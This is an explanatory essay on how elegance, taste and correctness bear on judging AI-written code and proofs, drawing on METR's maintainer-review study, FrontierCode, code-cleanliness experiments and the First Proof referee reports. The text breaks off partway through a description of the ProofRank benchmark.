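# Elegance, taste and correctness in judging code and mathematics written by AI

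## Correctness, elegance and taste: what the words mean

Programmers and mathematicians judge whether a piece of work is correct, which for a program means that it does what its users asked for and for a proof means that every step follows validly. They also call correct work elegant, clumsy or ugly, and many care about that verdict nearly as much. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write both programs and proofs. Other software can check much of what they write for correctness, but no comparable check exists for elegance. Whether the two judgements can be separated depends partly on facts about these systems and partly on what "elegance" and "separate" mean.

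### Two proofs about dominoes

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover this board. They cannot, and there are two very different ways to prove it.

One proof is an exhaustive search. A computer goes through the squares in reading order and stops at the first bare one. The domino that covers it must extend either to the right or downwards, because every square above it or to its left is already covered or missing. The computer tries one direction and carries on. When neither direction fits, it returns to the most recent choice with an untried option and takes that instead. A complete covering would be a sequence of 31 such choices, so there are at most 2³¹ sequences to try, about 2.1 billion, which a computer can get through. Every sequence hits a dead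 end, which proves that no complete covering exists.

The other way uses the colours. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so a domino always covers one dark square and one light one, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners share a colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists.

Both proofs correctly establish the same fact. The colouring argument also works unchanged for every larger board with an even number of squares per side, and for the removal of any two squares of the same colour, while the search has to start again for each case. One could also pose the puzzle on a blank grid, in which case the solver would have to think of adding the colours.

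That missing idea is why the puzzle has long been a challenge for automated reasoning, as *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) notes. Many solvers use resolution, a simple rule for combining logical clauses. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) reports that any resolution proof of the result must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Stronger methods avoid this growth. *Apply All, Prove Once* uses reusable lemmas and a form of counting, arithmetic modulo 3, to obtain proofs that are smaller than the formula stating the problem for boards with 380 or more squares per side.

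### How people check code and proofs

Programmers first check code by running it. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. Code that passes is right on those inputs but may be wrong on others. In a shared project, the programmer then submits the change as a "pull request". A maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into the project, reads it and merges it, asks for revisions or turns it down. The maintainer looks for mistakes that the tests missed and considers whether the next person will be able to read and change the code. Donald Knuth listed these merits separately in his 1974 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Programming as an Art*, with working correctly as the first way for a program to be good and being easy to change as the second.

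Mathematicians have mostly relied on readers to check proofs. In a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), the mathematician Will Sawin described how a proof usually develops, from a vague picture to words, a talk with a collaborator, calculations, a draft, comments from experts, and finally review by referees, the specialists whom a journal asks to examine a paper. Each stage can catch errors that earlier ones missed. Occasionally someone also rewrites the argument as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, so that a small trusted program can check every step. This leaves little doubt about the steps, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who campaigns for Lean, took it up after long disputes with a colleague over a flawed proof. "I reject beauty, I want rigour,"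 he said, according to an essay by Rita Ahmadi excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Beauty is the first test*.

The colouring proof can meet Buzzard's standard as well as the aesthetic one. In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Lawrence Paulson verified the impossibility result in Isabelle, another proof assistant. He concluded that a formalization should use the right level of abstraction.

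Without a proof assistant, a reader has to take more on trust from the domino search than from the colouring argument. In *Programming Considered as a Human Activity*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra imagined a mathematician with a program that factorizes large numbers. If the program prints factors, the mathematician can check them by multiplying. If it answers that the number is prime, the mathematician has nothing to multiply and no clear reason to believe the answer. Similarly, if the domino search had found a covering, anyone could have inspected it, but the answer "none" is only as reliable as the program. A reader can go through the colouring argument in a minute. The qualities that make it attractive also make it easier to verify, which is some reason to doubt that elegance is mere decoration.

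### Elegance, taste and vibe

People usually call a piece of work elegant because it is economical or clear, seems inevitable, or fits what surrounds it. G. H. Hardy made the best-known statement of elegance's importance in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), where he wrote, "Beauty is the first test". He thought ugly mathematics had no permanent place in the world.

One of Hardy's examples was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If the list of primes ended, multiplying them all together and adding 1 would give a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list. That number would therefore have a prime factor missing from the list. Hardy thought the proof combined a high degree of unexpectedness with inevitability and economy. He called the enumeration of cases one of the duller forms of mathematical argument, so he would have ranked the domino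 proof that enumerates cases below the other.

Hardy distinguished a theorem's beauty from its seriousness, by which he meant the significance of the ideas it connects, although he believed that beauty depended a good deal on seriousness. His example of an unserious truth, which he thought suited to a puzzle column, is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). He might well have said the same of the domino theorem, however neat its proof.

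The mathematician Paul Erdős joked that God keeps a book containing the perfect proof of every theorem. Aigner and Ziegler (1998) wrote *Proofs from THE BOOK* as a modest first approximation to it. Erdős's highest praise for a proof was "This one is from The Book", according to Quanta Magazine's *In Search of God's Perfect Proofs* (2018). His milder verdict, that a proof was correct but not from The Book, is more useful here. He would give it at other talks, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Math for Everyone* (2019).

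Programmers took over the word "elegance" from mathematicians. In *My hopes of computing science*, Dijkstra (1979) wrote that elegance in computing is "a matter of life and death", because programmers have so much room to make a mess. In a later course description, *Elegance and effective reasoning*, Dijkstra (1996) borrowed a dictionary's definition of "elegant" as "ingeniously simple and effective". He also held that mathematicians of very different kinds agree about elegant arguments far more than they realize, and said that they laugh when shown a new one. This is one man's observation, not a survey, but it could be tested.

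Knuth wanted to teach people to write beautiful programs, and he recalled the thrill of reading one in 1958. But he insisted that there is no one best style and that it is a mistake to force people into an unnatural mould. This may be compatible with Dijkstra's view, though it sounds like a flat contradiction. Dijkstra was talking about arguments and Knuth about ways of writing, and Knuth quoted Dijkstra's wish to help pupils find their own style.

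Taste is the judge's ability to tell better work from worse where the rules do not settle the matter. Henri Poincaré, in a 1908 essay quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), described the rules that guide a mathematician's choices as "felt rather than formulated". Mathematicians also speak of taste in choosing what to work on, and someone with good taste in problems may have poor taste in proofs. Philosophers have long disputed whether a person exercising taste detects a merit in the work or only expresses a liking.

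A vibe is cruder. It is a person's overall reaction to a piece of output, given without stated criteria, and it may reflect taste or just a pleasant layout. The word entered programming in February 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for building software by instructing a model and forgetting "that the code even exists". Willison (2025) objected that people were already stretching the term to all programming with AI help, and OpenSSF's *Vibe coding* excludes any case in which a human reviews the code. In the strict sense, then, a vibe coder reacts to the running application, so the vibe doesn't depend on the quality of the code.

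### The idea, the structure and the write-up

People who call a proof or program elegant may be praising different things. In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao listed more than twenty kinds of mathematical merit, with separate entries for insight, elegance, exposition and rigour. He wrote that nearly all of them except rigour are somewhat subjective. When judging a single piece of work, it helps to distinguish three things.

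The idea is the thought that makes the result possible. In the domino proof, the idea is to count colours. Shmuel Winograd found another proof by counting dominoes by direction. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares free in the second row, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third, and so on down the board. These seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. By the same reasoning along the columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. Many readers will enjoy this proof and still prefer the one that counts colours.

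The structure is how the argument or program fits together. Someone could take the colouring idea and list all 108 positions in which a domino can lie on the cut board, checking that each covers one dark and one light square. That proof would be much worse, even though it uses the same idea. A program's structure is its division into parts and the flow between them. Dijkstra rewrote several programs without the "goto" statement, which makes the machine jump to another place in the program. The new versions were harder to write, but he found every one shorter and clearer.

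The write-up is the wording, notation, variable names and comments on the page. As a young man, Dijkstra wrote the specification for a new computer in Amsterdam and was satisfied that it was precise. But within days, Dijkstra recalled, it was generally known as "The Appalling Prose".

A model could be good at one of these and poor at another. For instance, it might find a striking idea but take forty pages to explain it. An overall score for elegance would not show this difference.

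### Three senses of "separate"

"Can elegance be separated from correctness?" is really several questions, and the answers need not agree.

Elegance and correctness can each vary while the other stays fixed. The domino proofs differ in elegance but are all correct. Correctness can vary too, as an extension of the colouring argument shows. Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can always cover a chessboard with one dark and one light square removed. Extending this to every board with equal numbers of dark and light squares gives an argument that is as short and pretty as the true one, but false. If we remove the two neighbours of a corner, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour from the far side of the board, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner because both its neighbours are gone.

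Another question is whether a judge can grade correctness or elegance without knowing the other. Correctness is easy to grade alone, since a proof checker passes a tedious proof as readily as a graceful one. It is less clear whether elegance can be graded alone. A developer can give a person or an LLM judge (a language model asked to grade outputs) a rubric, or written list of criteria, that covers only elegance. But Hardy admired proofs partly because there is no escape from the conclusion, and Dijkstra's dictionary definition of elegance includes the word "effective". Readers who find a hole in a proof they called elegant also tend to change their minds about its elegance. Arguably, then, a judge who ignores correctness is grading only how elegant the work looks.

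The remaining question is whether striving for one quality leaves the other intact, and authorities disagree. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, reproached for his ugly methods, replied that elegance was for tailors and shoemakers. Dijkstra told that story to argue the opposite, that elegance is worthwhile because a clear program is easier to trust and its structure can also be used to make it run faster. Tao warned of a hypothetical field that produces ever shorter and more elegant proofs of its classical results but nothing new.

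Pursuing one quality hard can harm another, even when the two vary independently. A fast program can also be simple, but Knuth complained that programmers who cared only about efficiency had written needlessly complicated code, then lost the gain in debugging and maintenance. Developers of AI models face a similar choice when they decide what to reward in training. They can use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking, for example, whether the tests pass, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human preferences to score the output. How either choice affects the quality it leaves out has to be tested by experiment.

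## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Developers who reward a model for passing tests, or who rank models by how often they pass, use tests as a stand-in for correctness. But maintainers reject a good deal of code that passes, and in many cases that code doesn't work, so these rejections aren't only a matter of taste.

### What a test suite leaves open

A test checks a program on only one input. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so even a million tests leave almost all of them unchecked. A program that just looked up the tested inputs in a table of answers would pass without solving the general problem.

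Adding tests reduces this freedom, but no number of tests can distinguish two programs that behave identically on every input, even if they are written quite differently.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave real programming tasks to an agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run commands by itself. One task, from METR's *Research Update* (2025), was to add a function to a JavaScript library. The function cuts a piece out of a string and must count an emoji as one character even when the computer stores it as several. A human had already written such a function, with 26 tests.

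The human's version counts the characters, then steps through the string and copies the ones it needs. The agent's version lists the positions where one character ends and the next begins, then makes a single cut. Both should return the same strings for every input in the tests. But if someone asks for a piece starting at position 1.5, which none of the tests covers, the agent's version stops with an error message while the human's carries on. The agent's version also has a branch for strings with zero characters, which can never run because an earlier line sets the count to at least one. Tests cannot expose that branch because it never runs, but a careful reader can spot it in seconds.

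Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) with 731 public tasks taken from the histories of software projects. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Other tasks had tests that failed correct work because they required details missing from the instructions. OpenAI pointed out that programmers had written such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every good solution must do.

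### What maintainers rejected

METR's 2025 study was a first, small attempt to measure what the tests miss. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge, though four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One of the four also got the core of the task wrong. METR guessed that the passing submissions needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, while the tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours. Four submissions is a very small sample, though, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

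The follow-up fixed much of this. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark built from real issues in 12 projects. METR sent the maintainers only work that had passed the benchmark's tests. It put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time and asked the maintainers to review it as they normally would, without revealing who or what had written the code.

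METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection in this study is weaker evidence against a patch than it may seem. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On the adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher with the automated grader than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's summary was that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

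These figures assume that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on a small sample and found a wrongly failed patch for only 1 of 27 issues. It also considered whether maintainers were rejecting patches over minor remaining details. Even when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were roughly half their test scores.

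METR also expressed the gap in terms of a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. Both figures rely on extrapolation because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks, but the difference remains large however one treats them.

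The maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, where the patch passed the tests but did not solve the problem. The 24 points are therefore partly due to incomplete tests, not just ugly code.

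Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, drew a similar conclusion in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and thought the rejections might point to a shortage of tests. He attributed the complaints about code quality largely to the maintainers' own opinions. That may go too far, since whether a patch breaks a project's written standards is a matter of fact. But METR's code-quality category also includes judgments that another maintainer might not share.

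METR listed several limits of its study. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks run on every proposed change. They may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers part of one benchmark with a single agent set-up, and its newest model is now more than a year old. METR did not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thought better prompting would probably remove many of the quality complaints. It also looked at whether the gap was growing, but considered that result much less certain than the gap itself.

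### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

A benchmark could directly grade what tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped build 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They wrote down what they would require before merging a solution, and the benchmark checks those requirements by several methods.

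| What FrontierCode grades | How it does so |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, an LLM first adapts the tests or the code so that differences in naming don't matter |
| Damage to existing code, build errors, formatting | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files may change and by how much, sometimes with an LLM checking that the change stays within one part of a file |
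| Code quality | An LLM judge scores the change against a written instruction, and the score must reach a threshold |

A test that passes on both the broken and the repaired code cannot detect the fault, so requiring the agent's own tests to fail on the original code weeds out such tests automatically. This check may still let some weak tests through. When the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there yet.

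The scope limits address the habit of making unrelated changes, which ordinary tests cannot penalize. An agent might fix the reported issue and also reorganize three unrelated files. If those files still work, every test passes, but the maintainer has much more to read.

Each requirement is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as readability or a point of style. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, so elegant code with a serious bug earns nothing. A solution that passes them all gets a weighted total of the rubric items it satisfies. Maintainers can also make speed, scope or a particular way of writing something a blocker, so the division between blockers and non-blockers doesn't match the one between correctness and elegance.

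Rubrics can be as faulty as tests, so Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to break its rubric. The author first posed as a lazy programmer and tried to get a passing score with incorrect or incomplete work, then wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether the rubric would wrongly fail it. Finally, the author wrote four solutions of different quality and checked that their scores spread out as intended.

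Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly passes solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. Cognition has an interest in the outcome because it trains coding models and sells an agent. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, which is reasonable for a benchmark but prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the rubrics. One of the tasks it has published is more informative than any score.

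### Two patches that print the same text

The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The program prints warnings in many places, and the maintainer wants them all to go through one new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the stream that programs conventionally use for problems. It must do so whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

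Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's rubric requires the whole message to go through the helper. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the others straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`. With the messages shortened, the two versions look like this:

```cpp
// Required by the maintainer
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
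              << "Other tools may stop working.\n";

// Written by the model
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may stop working.\n";
```

Both programs show the user exactly the same text, and both pass a test that compares their output. But the model's version scores zero because it doesn't meet the requirement, which is a blocker.

The difference appears if the maintainer later decides to send warnings to a log file. In the required version, one edit to `LOG_WARNING()` redirects every message in full. In the model's version, the same edit sends the first line of each long warning to the file and leaves the rest on the screen. The model's code works correctly only while the helper writes to `std::cerr`, as it does today, but the helper exists so that maintainers can change where warnings go.

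One could argue that this is an ordinary failure to follow instructions, since the maintainer asked for a function that would "encapsulate all warning logs" and the second line of a warning is surely part of the warning. But the model also had to use the helper for every instance of "warning: <message>", and a literal reader could say that only the first line fits that pattern. Whether the patch is incorrect or merely in poor taste depends on how much of the maintainer's purpose one counts as part of the request.

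### Four kinds of complaint

The example suggests a way to sort complaints about working code. What people call bad taste can be an undetected bug, a bug that a later change would cause, a breach of local convention, or something else.

In METR's functional rejections, the patch has a bug that appears on some input nobody tested. A reviewer may at first notice only that the code looks odd, and may even describe the problem as one of style, but these complaints belong under correctness because a suitable test would reveal the bug.

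The program works correctly with the `LOG_WARNING` patch, but a later change could cause a bug. The reviewer is predicting which changes the project will probably want and how many places each one will affect. Someone could test such a prediction by redirecting the helper to a file, running the program and looking for warnings that still go to `std::cerr`. A maintainer could also add a check that searches the code for warnings written directly to `std::cerr`. No one can test every possible future change, so the reviewer has to judge which ones are likely. That skill is arguably a large part of what programmers mean by taste, but later events can show that a reviewer was wrong.

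Local conventions vary from project to project. In Discourse's *AI Can Code (But It Doesn’t Care About Quality)*, a technical lead at the forum-software company listed signs that make a reviewer suspicious of a pull request, including a style unlike the surrounding code, too many comments, and a new kind of pop-up window in a project that already has a component for pop-up windows. The same patch might be fine in a project without that component. Automatic tools can enforce written conventions, such as spacing and variable names. The lead also mentioned code that doesn't fit the "vibe" of the codebase, which seems to mean conventions that regular contributors have absorbed but never recorded. Newcomers and models both have to infer these conventions by reading the code.

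The remaining disagreements are about code that is correct, robust and conventional. The two string functions described earlier are a rough example, if we delete the useless branch from the agent's version and suppose that the project has no rule about error messages. The human's version goes through the string twice, first to count the characters and then to copy them, while the agent's version goes through it once and stores the positions. Some programmers will find the single cut neater, and others will object to building a list only to use two of its entries. Neither version seems likely to cause a bug, and no project's style guide would settle the disagreement.

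A complaint can belong under several of these headings. The second pop-up component breaks a convention, but it could also cause a bug later if someone fixes a fault in one component and forgets the other. A complaint can also change category. A maintainer who keeps objecting to the same pattern may write a rule against it, and the pattern then becomes a breach of convention that a program can detect.

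Neither METR's results nor FrontierCode's show how large the remainder is. METR's "code quality" reason covers likely future bugs, breaches of convention and pure preference, and FrontierCode's LLM judge grades against instructions that may concern any of the three. The remainder could be fairly small. It is also the only one of the four parts that is clearly independent of whether the program works in its project, now or later.

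### Is cleaner code easier to change?

A reviewer who rejects working code because it will cause trouble later is relying on a factual claim, that some kinds of code take more work to change than others. Researchers have tested this claim with human programmers and, more recently, with AI agents.

Much of the evidence uses CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each file. The score falls when a file contains "code smells" such as duplicated logic or nested conditions. CodeScene sells the tool, and Markus Borg, who works there, co-wrote three of the studies below. One of these, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), summarizes earlier work on 39 commercial codebases, in which files with low scores had more defects and took considerably longer to develop. This is what the reviewers would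 predict, but the hardest parts of a system may be both messy and full of bugs because they are hard, in which case tidying them would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the program's behaviour fixed and varying only the code. They used six pairs of codebases. For three pairs, they had agents make a tidy codebase worse by repeating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy codebase. The agents reran the tests as they worked to check that the behaviour stayed the same. Trivedi and Schmitt then had Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt 33 new tasks, each ten times on the tidy version and ten times on the messy one, for a total of 660 trials.

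The agent did no better on the cleaner code, where its work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests, compared with 92.1% on the messier code. But on the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the short chunks of text a model processes) and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The results varied a lot around these averages. In the cleaner version, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on tasks that involved several parts of a program, but 1.8% more on tasks centred on one dense piece of code. Two cases suggest why. In one codebase, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called helpers with descriptive names. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up had left the central logic alone and spread the surrounding work over more functions, and the agent read 8% more. Trivedi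 and Schmitt defined "cleaner" as breaking fewer of an automatic analyser's rules, and code can evidently improve by that measure without becoming easier to navigate.

Both researchers work at SonarSource, which makes the analyser, and they wrote the tasks themselves. They did not check whether the agent's changes broke anything outside the hidden tests, so cleaner code might be safer in ways they did not measure. Their result still counts against the strong claim that messy code makes a capable agent fail.

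Names in code seem to affect how well models perform, even when nothing else differs. Trivedi and Schmitt describe an experiment by Le and colleagues (2025), who replaced the names in working code with uninformative ones and asked models to summarize it. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 87.3% to 58.7%.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked models to refactor Python programs from coding competitions, which means reorganizing the code without changing what it does. They then ran the programs' tests to see what had broken. On a set of 5,000 programs, all five medium-sized models broke a smaller share of the "healthy" programs, those that had scored 9 or more for CodeHealth, than of the rest. The most reliable of the five, a Qwen model from Alibaba, broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28%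 of the others.

The difference was smaller for stronger systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the healthy programs and 16% of the others, and Claude Code broke about 4% and 5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Better models may be able to cope with worse code. But the researchers tested these two systems on only 1,000 programs because of the expense, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

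Agents also seem to use fewer tokens when reviewing healthier code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran the same team of reviewing and repairing agents on 465 pull requests, using three different models. They registered their hypothesis after the reviewing agents had started but before the repairing agent ran. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use, but the association disappeared when they adjusted for file size. They think poor structure increases token use by producing longer files for agents to read. It could also be that longer files take more tokens to read and the quality score predicts nothing beyond file size. Because the study was observational, it can't show which explanation is right.

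None of this shows whether people find AI-assisted code harder to maintain. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a controlled trial on that question with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then gave each solution to a new developer, chosen at random, who had to extend it without AI help.

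The trial found no clear difference. The median time for the second task was 136 minutes for developers who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others, but individual times varied so widely that a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56). The finished programs had nearly identical CodeHealth scores, 8.49 and 8.44, and the same median test coverage of 70%. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code made already complex functions worse more often (55% of cases against 31%), but they also simplified such functions more often.

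This null result does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second task handed in a valid solution. The trial took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole features on their own were common. It also compared code by origin rather than quality, and the two groups' code scored about the same for quality, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when someone inherits bad code.

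Each developer in the trial made one change to a small program, and Claude Code did one task at a time in the SonarSource experiment. If the harm from poor code builds up over years of changes, neither study could detect it. *Echoes of AI* cites a longer study by He and colleagues (2026), who followed 806 GitHub projects that had either adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, or served as comparisons. Adopting Cursor led developers to produce much more code, but it also substantially increased the code's complexity and the number of warnings from automatic analysers. He and colleagues concluded that the early gains in speed tend to give way to a growing maintenance burden.

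## Proofs that are correct and still disliked

A maintainer who dislikes working code may have noticed a bug that the tests missed, or may expect the next change to cause one. Neither explanation applies to a formal proof, because once a proof checker has accepted every step, the proof has no hidden mistakes and the theorem stays true whatever mathematicians do next. Most AI systems still write proofs in ordinary prose, which people have to check, but experts can usually settle whether a proof is correct. If they agree that it is and still dislike it, they must be objecting to something else.

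Nikhil Srivastava, a mathematician at Berkeley, had this reaction to an AI proof of one of his own results. It was the fourth of ten research questions that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed in *First Proof* to test AI. They had answered every question but had not published the answers, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The test was open to anyone for a week. Nobody formally graded the attempts, and estimates of the AI systems' success vary. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the systems solved at least six of the ten, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* puts the number at up to eight, counting partial solutions.

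Srivastava discussed the AI proof in a public lecture called "The Uncanny Valley of Proof". Orzel reports in *Beauty Is a Trap?* that he accepted it was correct but said he was "repulsed" by it. The proof he and his students had found makes one big jump, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object, and the rest then seems inevitable. His response to the steps in the AI proof was "Yes, you can do that, but why?" Each step was valid and reasonable, but no overall narrative connected them.

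This is the opinion of one man, who was judging a rival to his own proof and knew that a machine had written the rival. But he praised an AI proof of one of Erdős's problems in the same lecture, so he wasn't objecting to machine-written proofs in general.

### What referees said about correct proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, in which four AI systems worked on ten new problems without human help. Thirty experts refereed the solutions, with two or three reading each one. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees could not favour a particular system. The referees knew that the solutions came from AI, however, so a general prejudice against machine writing could still have affected their reports.

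The referees could grade a solution as "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. A solution with a mistake needed only minor revisions if they would trust an expert to correct it without showing them the correction. The organizers also told them that a comprehensible and correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". A pass, meaning either of the top two grades, therefore showed that the mathematics was right or nearly right, but very little about the quality of the writing.

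Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and five of those were essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The most successful system, ProofCouncil, produced passing solutions to six problems, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). It is a program from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several models many times.

The referees criticized the writing of all five flawless solutions. Two of the solutions were to a problem about lattices. One used the same general strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as a referee put it. The other was a jumble of technical arguments with no explanation of their purpose, which made it hard to check line by line.

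The referees were harsher about some of the other solutions. One correct solution to a topology problem used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees agreed that it was too badly written to publish. Another included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. None of the solutions to a geometry problem included a diagram, and the referees called part of one "inelegant" because it worked through calculations without explaining the ideas behind them. Solutions often covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and the hardest step too briefly.

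Such writing isn't inevitable. Two of the systems, both using GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, solved the first problem correctly with the same main idea, and their solutions differed mostly in the write-up. The referees found one so pedantic that they had trouble following it. They thought the other had the best exposition of the four attempts, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution.

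Well-written proofs were not always correct either. The referees called one attempt at a matroid problem generally lucid and readable, but rejected it because the crucial step was missing.

They also found missing or wrong citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. One followed parts of a paper by the geometer Richard Schwartz line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without mentioning it. Referees would probably have rejected a human's paper for this at once. Failing to give credit is a fault of scholarship rather than elegance, but it also makes a proof harder to check, because readers have to track down the "standard" results themselves.

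Many complaints about exposition are partly complaints that the proofs are hard to check. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them, and that Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, considered this difficulty one of the main findings. A formal version of each proof would remove the problem of checking, but it would not supply the concepts missing from the lattice proof or answer Srivastava's "but why?"

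For the third batch, in October 2026, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, using newer models, answered nine of ten problems correctly, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. Since only one answer was wrong, most of the badly written ones must have been correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without such a program around it, got seven right, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches into a single success rate.

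### How ProofRank measures style

Referees are expensive, and their comments are hard to combine. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure some of the same qualities automatically. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 high-school competition problems with known final answers. Models must give both the answer and a full proof.

A proof first has to pass a correctness filter. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checks the final answer, then whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, the filter was right 93.5% of the time, judging by a stronger model's verdicts and the researchers' review of the disagreements. Petrov and colleagues compare two models only on problems that both solved correctly, so a weak model gets no advantage from having solved only the easy ones.

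They use five measures. The first, conciseness, depends on how much padding a proof contains. A model shortens the proof p as far as it can without changing the logic, which gives a compressibility ratio:

C(p) = |p| / |shortened p|

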